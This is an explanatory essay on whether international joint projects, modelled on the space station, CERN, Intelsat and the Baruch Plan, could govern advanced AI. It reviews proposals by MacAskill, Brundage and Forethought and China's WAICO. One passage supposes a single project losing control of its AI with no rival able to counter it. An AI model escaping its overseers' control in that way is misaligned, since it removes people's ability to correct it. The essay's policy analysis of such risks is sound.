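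In January 1998 the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and 11 European countries signed the agreement that still governs the station. It puts the United States in charge of overall management. The partners try to reach consensus, and NASA can settle many disputes if they fail. But each partner owns the modules it supplied, keeps legal control over them, and can leave with a year's notice.

The partners avoid paying one another in cash where they can. Europe built two modules for NASA in exchange for the launch of its own laboratory. Canada supplied a robotic arm and gets 2.3% of the research time outside the Russian section, while NASA gets 76.6%.

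Russian thrusters keep the station in orbit, and American solar panels supply the power. In *From Russia With Love*, the economist Stephen Roach says he thinks the partnership has lasted because neither side could run the station without the other. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NASA broke off most of its other work with Russia but kept the station going. Only Russian rockets could carry American astronauts there at the time, and Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister, suggested that the Americans use a trampoline. In 2022 Rogozin, by then head of the Russian space agency, hinted that the station might fall out of orbit without Russian help. His successor said Russia would leave after 2024, but Russia later agreed to stay until 2028.

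Depending on a rival for transport to the station was expensive. NASA paid Russia roughly $20 million a seat in 2008 and about $90 million in 2020, the year American spacecraft began carrying astronauts there again.

### Would the same arrangement work for AI?

Roach proposes the space station as a model for American and Chinese work on AI, quantum computing and nuclear fusion. He wants joint laboratories and shared data, with enough money and equipment committed that either country would lose a lot by leaving. The two countries have had a science agreement since 1979, but when they renewed it in December 2024 they left out companies, universities and new technologies such as AI. Rufo Guerreschi, who campaigns for a global AI laboratory, also cites the station as a model, but in *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* he considers the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy a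 better one.

Russia joined the station after the Cold War ended. During the race to the Moon, President Kennedy twice proposed that the two superpowers go together. Khrushchev refused because he feared a joint expedition would expose secrets about Soviet defences, according to ZNetwork's *The AI Race and the Space Race*. American and Soviet crews first met in orbit in 1975, six years after the Americans won the race to the Moon. This history suggests that rivals find it easier to work together once the race is over, which would be too late to avoid an AI race.

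The station also has little military value. Sharing it gives away some engineering knowledge but doesn't make a country easier to conquer. A reader replying to Roach argued that AI is different because it is also a source of military and economic power, and Washington increasingly treats dependence on China as a security risk.

Roach is right that neither Russia nor the United States could have built this particular station alone, but Russia had been running a smaller one, Mir, by itself since 1986. The partners made themselves dependent on each other by dividing the work as they did. The United States and China could try to do the same with AI, for example by splitting a model's encryption keys so that neither could run it without the other.

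Members of a joint AI project could still train their own models at home. The space station's partners never had to promise not to build a second station, because a second one wouldn't have threatened anybody. A joint AI project would end the race only if its members also stopped their competing projects, and verifying this would require the same checks as an agreement to stop developing advanced AI.

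China has never been a partner in the International Space Station. Since 2011, American law has barred NASA from working directly with China without special clearance. China launched the first part of its own station in 2021 and finished it in 2022. An AI project that left China out could likewise lead it to build its own advanced AI.

The United States and China both belong to ITER, a project to build an experimental fusion reactor in France. The other members are the European Union, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. All seven signed the agreement in 2006, contribute mostly equipment, and share the technology. ITER shows that a joint project can include both countries. But its members hoped to start the reactor in 2016 and now expect to begin research in 2034. They can tolerate that delay because none of them expects to lose a war if a rival develops fusion first.

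A joint institute for safety research would be a more modest step. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* recommends copying the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries set up in Austria in 1972, during the Vietnam War. Its researchers study shared problems such as biodiversity and migration. An AI version wouldn't need to hold any country's best models, so governments would risk less by joining, but it wouldn't stop them from racing.

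### CERN, Intelsat and the Baruch Plan

People who design joint AI projects draw on three other precedents as well as the station.

| | Members | Control | Secrecy | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | 15 governments, including Russia but not China | Consensus where possible, with American leadership | Partners share what they need to run the station safely | Research time in return for contributions |
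| CERN | About two dozen states, mostly European | One vote for each member | Scientists publish their results | Anyone can use the results |
| Intelsat, from 1964 | The United States and its allies, then much of the world | Votes in proportion to use, with 60.1% for the United States at first | Members share technical information | Satellite service and a return on investment |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Meant for all countries | An international authority, with no veto over punishments | The United States would release its secrets in stages | Peaceful atomic energy for all |

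Twelve European countries founded CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Its founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to make its results available to everyone. This suits particle physics, because nobody can use the results to attack another country. An AI laboratory that published everything would give its most dangerous models to anyone with enough chips to run them.

CERN's experience also supports Roach's point about dependence. CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine, and it could do so because its machines run without Russian help. The space station's partners could not do the same because the station needed Russian help.

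Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States could have built one alone, but it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence in poorer countries, and serving those countries jointly with other nations would look better than imposing an American system on them. In 1964 the United States signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The first satellite went up the next year, and the network reached every continent by 1969.

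The voting rules gave America's allies some influence without letting them run the project. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed some European votes. For decisions such as those on budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans couldn't block a launch forever. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

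The United States got these favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40%. The Soviet Union started a rival network in 1971, but it stayed small. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001, after cheaper competitors appeared and the end of the Cold War removed much of America's reason for supporting it.

Forethought accepts that AI matters much more than satellites, both militarily and economically. Armed forces built their own satellite systems, so the civilian network never had to carry their secrets. But a joint project to build superintelligence would produce military technology whether or not its members wanted it.

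The Baruch Plan was the most ambitious of these arrangements, and the only one meant to stop an arms race. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries would still be able to use atomic energy for research and medicine. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a revised version under which no country could veto the punishment of a violator.

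The plan failed mainly because it required the Soviet Union to give up its chance of a bomb before the United States gave up the bombs it had. American scientists would also have kept their knowledge whatever happened. The Soviets wanted the United States to destroy its weapons first. They also objected to losing their veto in an organisation where America's friends had most of the votes, and to letting foreign inspectors travel around a closed country. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union was the one country whose consent mattered, though Guerreschi calls the vote a near success. Stalin already had his own bomb programme, and historians disagree about whether he would have accepted any version of the plan.

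China would probably raise similar objections to an American plan for AI, because it would be giving up its own attempt at superintelligence while American companies kept the better models and most of the chips.

### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill describes the most detailed design for a joint project. He only tentatively favours it and expects many of the details to be wrong. The main idea, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to let the United States run the project day to day while giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions.

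The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, so that China would be more likely to join later. He assumes the United States wouldn't accept China as a founder, so China could join only as an ordinary member.

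The members would buy shares in the project. The United States would hold 52%, the other founders 15%, and countries that followed the rules 10%. The remaining 23% would go on sale in stages to other countries and to companies, but companies would get no votes.

The United States could therefore make most decisions alone. Major decisions would need the support of two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include which values to build into the AI, when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The vote requirement might not restrain the United States at all. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold at least 52 of the remaining 77 shares, or 67.5% of the votes. The founder requirement would restrain it, because the United States would need the approval of five of its eight allies, so any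 four could block a decision.

MacAskill also wants to keep the United States from taking over. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut them all down. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. But a model has to be unlocked to run, so a government that seized a data centre during a run might be able to copy the model before anyone cut the power.

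#### The monopoly

Members would agree not to train models with more than 10^27 operations without the project's approval. The project would also check that an approved model was not being built to automate AI research. It would hire one or more companies to build the project's own models and pay for training runs three to ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt.

This would bring AGI sooner. MacAskill accepts that because, like Aschenbrenner, he wants a lead large enough to allow a pause during an intelligence explosion.

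His threshold already looks too high, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below a tenth of it. The draft treaty would let the project change the threshold.

#### What outsiders would get

A country that stayed out of the project but stopped training the largest models would be "in good standing". It could buy access to the project's AI, trade in AI products and receive part of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Nonmembers that kept training such models would lose all trade related to AI.

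This is a poor offer for China. Half of the 10% for countries in good standing would be divided equally among them and half by population, so China would get about 1% of the shares in return for giving up its most advanced work. Even if it bought all 23% on sale, it would hold about 24% of the shares and couldn't block any decision the founders agreed on. China might still accept if it were so far behind that it had no other way to get the technology. But it is now only months behind, and would more likely see the project as an attempt by the United States to win the race with its allies' help.

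MacAskill calls the arrangement interim, and its members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This copies Intelsat, where the allies did gain power in the second agreement. But America's advantage in satellites was never large enough for it to ignore its allies. If the AGI project succeeded, the United States might be so powerful by the second negotiation that it would not need to give any power up.

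### Brundage's "CERN for AI"

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, would wait longer before pooling the work on more capable AI. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes a project that would begin with a few companies and countries and grow in four overlapping steps:

1. The members design and build chips and data centres secure enough to keep out the most capable spies.
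2. They combine their safety research, test one another's models, and agree on how much risk to accept at each later stage.
3. They pool computing power, engineers and research secrets to build AI well beyond human ability.
4. They share the results with the world, for example by giving remote access to the best models and releasing weaker ones.

The order matters because a project that pooled its secrets first would be a very attractive target for thieves. The first two steps would be useful even if the members never reached the third. For instance, companies could agree to test one another's models without merging anything.

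Brundage suggests that members join gradually. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. If they kept tripling their shares, each would have committed 81% by the fifth round. A company that distrusted its partner could stop after the third round having risked only 9%. Members could also sign promises that took effect only once enough others had signed.

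He wants to build the AI in one project while spreading power over it among many people. Governments and the public would help write the rules for how the AI behaves. They would also discuss how much risk to accept, for example whether the next advance would be worth a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. People chosen at random might make some decisions, so that a country with a secret project couldn't use its votes to slow everyone else down.

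Brundage wants the United States to lead from the start, with its close allies and the main chip-making countries joining early. He thinks the project can't put off the question of China for long. He hopes that if the early security work is open enough, China might trust the project and join. If it didn't, he thinks the project could still stay ahead, because it would draw on ideas from around the world and leak fewer of them. He admits that China might by then make enough chips of its own to compete.

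The project would therefore have to let outsiders see enough to trust it without revealing its methods. Brundage suggests dividing its secrets among separate teams so that no single spy could take everything, but he recognises that too much separation could make trust impossible. He also hasn't decided what to do about military uses. The real CERN can exclude them because armies have little use for its discoveries, whereas every member's defence ministry would want what an AI project built.

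Brundage knows that his plan resembles the Baruch Plan and might fail in the same way. He is somewhat hopeful because private companies developed AI, whereas a secret military programme developed the atomic bomb. He also points out that the supply of advanced chips depends on very few companies. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes all of the most advanced chip-printing machines. North Korea built nuclear weapons fairly cheaply, but it could not make these machines.

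### Restricting only the most dangerous work

A joint project might not need to control all advanced AI. Forethought has proposed that such a project hold a monopoly only on very large training runs meant to produce dangerous abilities. The most worrying of these is the ability to do AI research, because it could set off an intelligence explosion. The project would also control work on abilities such as designing new pathogens. Companies could still build and sell other advanced AI.

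The Acheson–Lilienthal committee had proposed dividing atomic energy in much the same way, reserving the work that could lead to a bomb for an international authority and leaving the rest to individual countries.

Forethought describes two ways to enforce the rule. The law could require companies to apply for permission before any very large training run and accept supervision during it. Only a handful of companies can afford such runs, so the project could place its own supervisors inside each of them. Or the law could require no permission and only ban large models that are good at automating AI research, which would be less restrictive but riskier. Forethought compares this ban with laws against financial fraud, which work even though no law can list every kind of fraud.

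Governments would also pay for AI that helps people cope with rapid change, such as systems that forecast events, analyse policies or find treaties that would benefit both sides. A country could even benefit from a rival having some of these systems. For example, if China had AI that was better at finding acceptable compromises, the United States would benefit too.

This plan would restrict companies and outside countries less than a ban on all frontier training, so both would have less reason to resist it. But it depends on separating dangerous abilities from useful ones, and the agents that companies sell for writing software also speed up AI research. A rule strict enough to slow automated research might require companies to weaken one of their most valuable products. Forethought admits that a buyer might also be able to retrain a permitted model to do forbidden work.

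### What companies would give up

Each plan would require the leading AI companies to give up something different. Under MacAskill's plan, they could no longer train the largest models for themselves, and the project would own whatever it paid them to build. One or a few companies would win the contract, and the rest could buy non-voting shares in the project. Under Brundage's plan, companies would keep their businesses for longer, but they would have to let competitors look for faults in their models and eventually share the research secrets that set them apart. Forethought's narrower plan would leave companies the most freedom, but they would have to accept supervisors in their offices and could not use their own AI to build better AI.

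Brundage thinks companies might agree because governments could otherwise regulate them much more harshly or nationalise them. Companies could also earn money from building and supplying the project. They would probably need permission under competition law, since rivals can't normally agree to stop competing just because they say doing so is safer.

The American government has pushed a powerful company aside for a joint project before. In July 1962 AT&T launched a communications satellite, Telstar, and seemed likely to dominate the business. The following month Congress created a company, COMSAT, to represent the United States in a global satellite system, and COMSAT later managed that system, Intelsat. Telephone companies, including AT&T, could own half of COMSAT, and the public owned the rest. But AT&T had only one experimental satellite in orbit, while today's AI companies have customers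 worldwide and investors who have paid for a chance at far larger profits. Congress would have to take much more from these companies, and doing so would get harder every year.

### Would a joint project reduce the danger?

A single project would have no close competitors among its members, so it could take more time over safety. Its safety researchers could also all work on the same leading model instead of being divided among several companies. But none of the other founders in MacAskill's plan has a national project close to the frontier, so most of this benefit would come from merging American companies, which the United States could do without allies. MacAskill likewise credits an international project with less racing than private companies, but he sees its main advantage over an American government project as limiting what one country can do with AGI.

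The allies' ability to prevent misuse of the AI would depend on their independence. Suppose an American president wanted to misuse it and each of the eight allies had a 20% chance of going along. If they decided independently, the president would get the necessary five only about 1% of the time. If American pressure raised each ally's chance to 50%, the president would succeed 36% of the time. Most of these allies rely on the United States for their defence, so they might find it hard to refuse.

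*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that many forms of international restraint would centralise AI development and concentrate power. Competing companies at least limit what any one of them can do. If there were only one project and it lost control of its AI, or the wrong people took charge of it, nobody else would have comparable AI to use against it. This is a strong objection to any monopoly, including one that a country gains by winning the race outright.

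More members would mean more opportunities for spies. If each of nine countries had an independent 3% chance of letting a secret out in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be about 24%. Dividing a model's weights among the members would help, because a thief would need several pieces. But a new training method can't be divided this way, and a researcher can carry it in her head.

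Joint projects also tend to be slow. The station's partners took 13 years to assemble it after signing the 1998 agreement. Intelsat was much faster, partly because a few countries wrote its first rules and left most decisions to the Americans. An AI project could copy Intelsat's rule that lowered the required majority after 60 days. A slow project would be safer in some ways, but only if nobody outside it could catch up.

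A coalition of the United States and its allies would have more money, talent and chips than the United States alone, and so a larger lead over China, the main country that could compete with it. But if Chinese leaders saw the coalition as an attempt to dominate them, they would have more reason to race or to sabotage the project. MacAskill considers a project led by the United Nations as an alternative. It would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but he thinks it is less feasible, and disputes in the Security Council could paralyse it.

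Another proposal in Forethought's series would bring in other countries later. Once AI reached certain agreed abilities, the United States would pause its most advanced work for a month and invite other nations to draft treaties on how to manage what came next. A month is very little time to negotiate with China, but the countries could at least agree to extend the pause.

### The organisation China has started

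The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China and 28 other countries formed in July 2026, is the largest new international body for AI, but it isn't a joint project to build advanced AI. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members by early August, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran. None of MacAskill's nine founders was on the list. In November, Xinhua reported that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify its agreement. The members were still setting up the organisation.

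A council makes WAICO's decisions and a secretariat carries them out. Its first priority is to help poorer countries use AI, through training, joint research and policy exchanges. It will also match countries that need AI with suppliers, encourage open-source development, and support the UN's work on AI governance. SESEC's account mentions no plan to pool computing power for a frontier model or to limit what members may build.

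WAICO operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026), though UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. He said at the launch that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi Jinping presented the organisation as a response to calls from developing countries.

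SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and asks whether WAICO's members will end up adopting Chinese standards. Most members have little AI industry, so China will probably have a lot of influence whatever the voting rules are. The United States had similar motives when it started Intelsat. It wanted to bring technology to poorer countries before its rival did, and Intelsat's members got a useful service as a result of that rivalry.

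WAICO could still become a place to negotiate limits, because any country can join and the council can admit observers. For now, it mostly helps China in the commercial race. If the United States responded with a project like MacAskill's, much of the world could end up in one of two AI blocs.

### What middle powers could do alone

Vashistha (2026) points out in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that most countries have little say in how the United States and China build and test AI. A few of them could demand more say. MacAskill suggests that a group of democracies form a coalition and then bargain with Washington. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold ASML's chipmaking machines, and other members could threaten to close their markets to American AI or stop their citizens from working on it.

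These threats would be risky to carry out. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in California, so the United States could stop the Dutch from building them. Japan, South Korea and Germany depend on American troops. MacAskill grants that such threats seem unlikely today but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed an American superintelligence could soon leave them powerless. The threats might not need to be very convincing, because his plan asks the United States to give up so little.

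Middle powers could also build advanced AI themselves, in what MacAskill calls an "Airbus for AGI". Several European governments backed Airbus from around 1970 because their aircraft makers could not compete with Boeing individually, and Airbus took about three decades to catch up with Boeing. In 2025, the European Union announced plans for AI data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Even if the chips were no better than Nvidia's H100, one such data centre could do about 3.4 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, more than most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed for training. Europe would still have to attract researchers and match the methods of the leading companies, which have many more chips for experiments.

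A smaller effort has already begun. AI Productivity's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition* describes a plan for institutions in Switzerland, India, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore to explore pooling their chips, data and researchers. About 30 people attended a meeting in Paris, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun is the project's chief science adviser. The project might give its members useful models that neither superpower controls, but it is far from competing with the most advanced models.

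If such a project caught up, it would add a third competitor to the race. MacAskill lists the possibility that middle powers would threaten to cut corners on safety, or to sell their models to China, unless the United States let them join. A coalition that wanted less racing could instead promise to use its chips only in a joint project, which would make it a more valuable partner without adding another competitor.

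When the United States proposed Intelsat, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology. They still got a rule that the Americans needed some of their votes. The Dutch and the Japanese have more to bargain with in AI, but they can use it only if they agree on joint terms before the United States offers each a separate deal.
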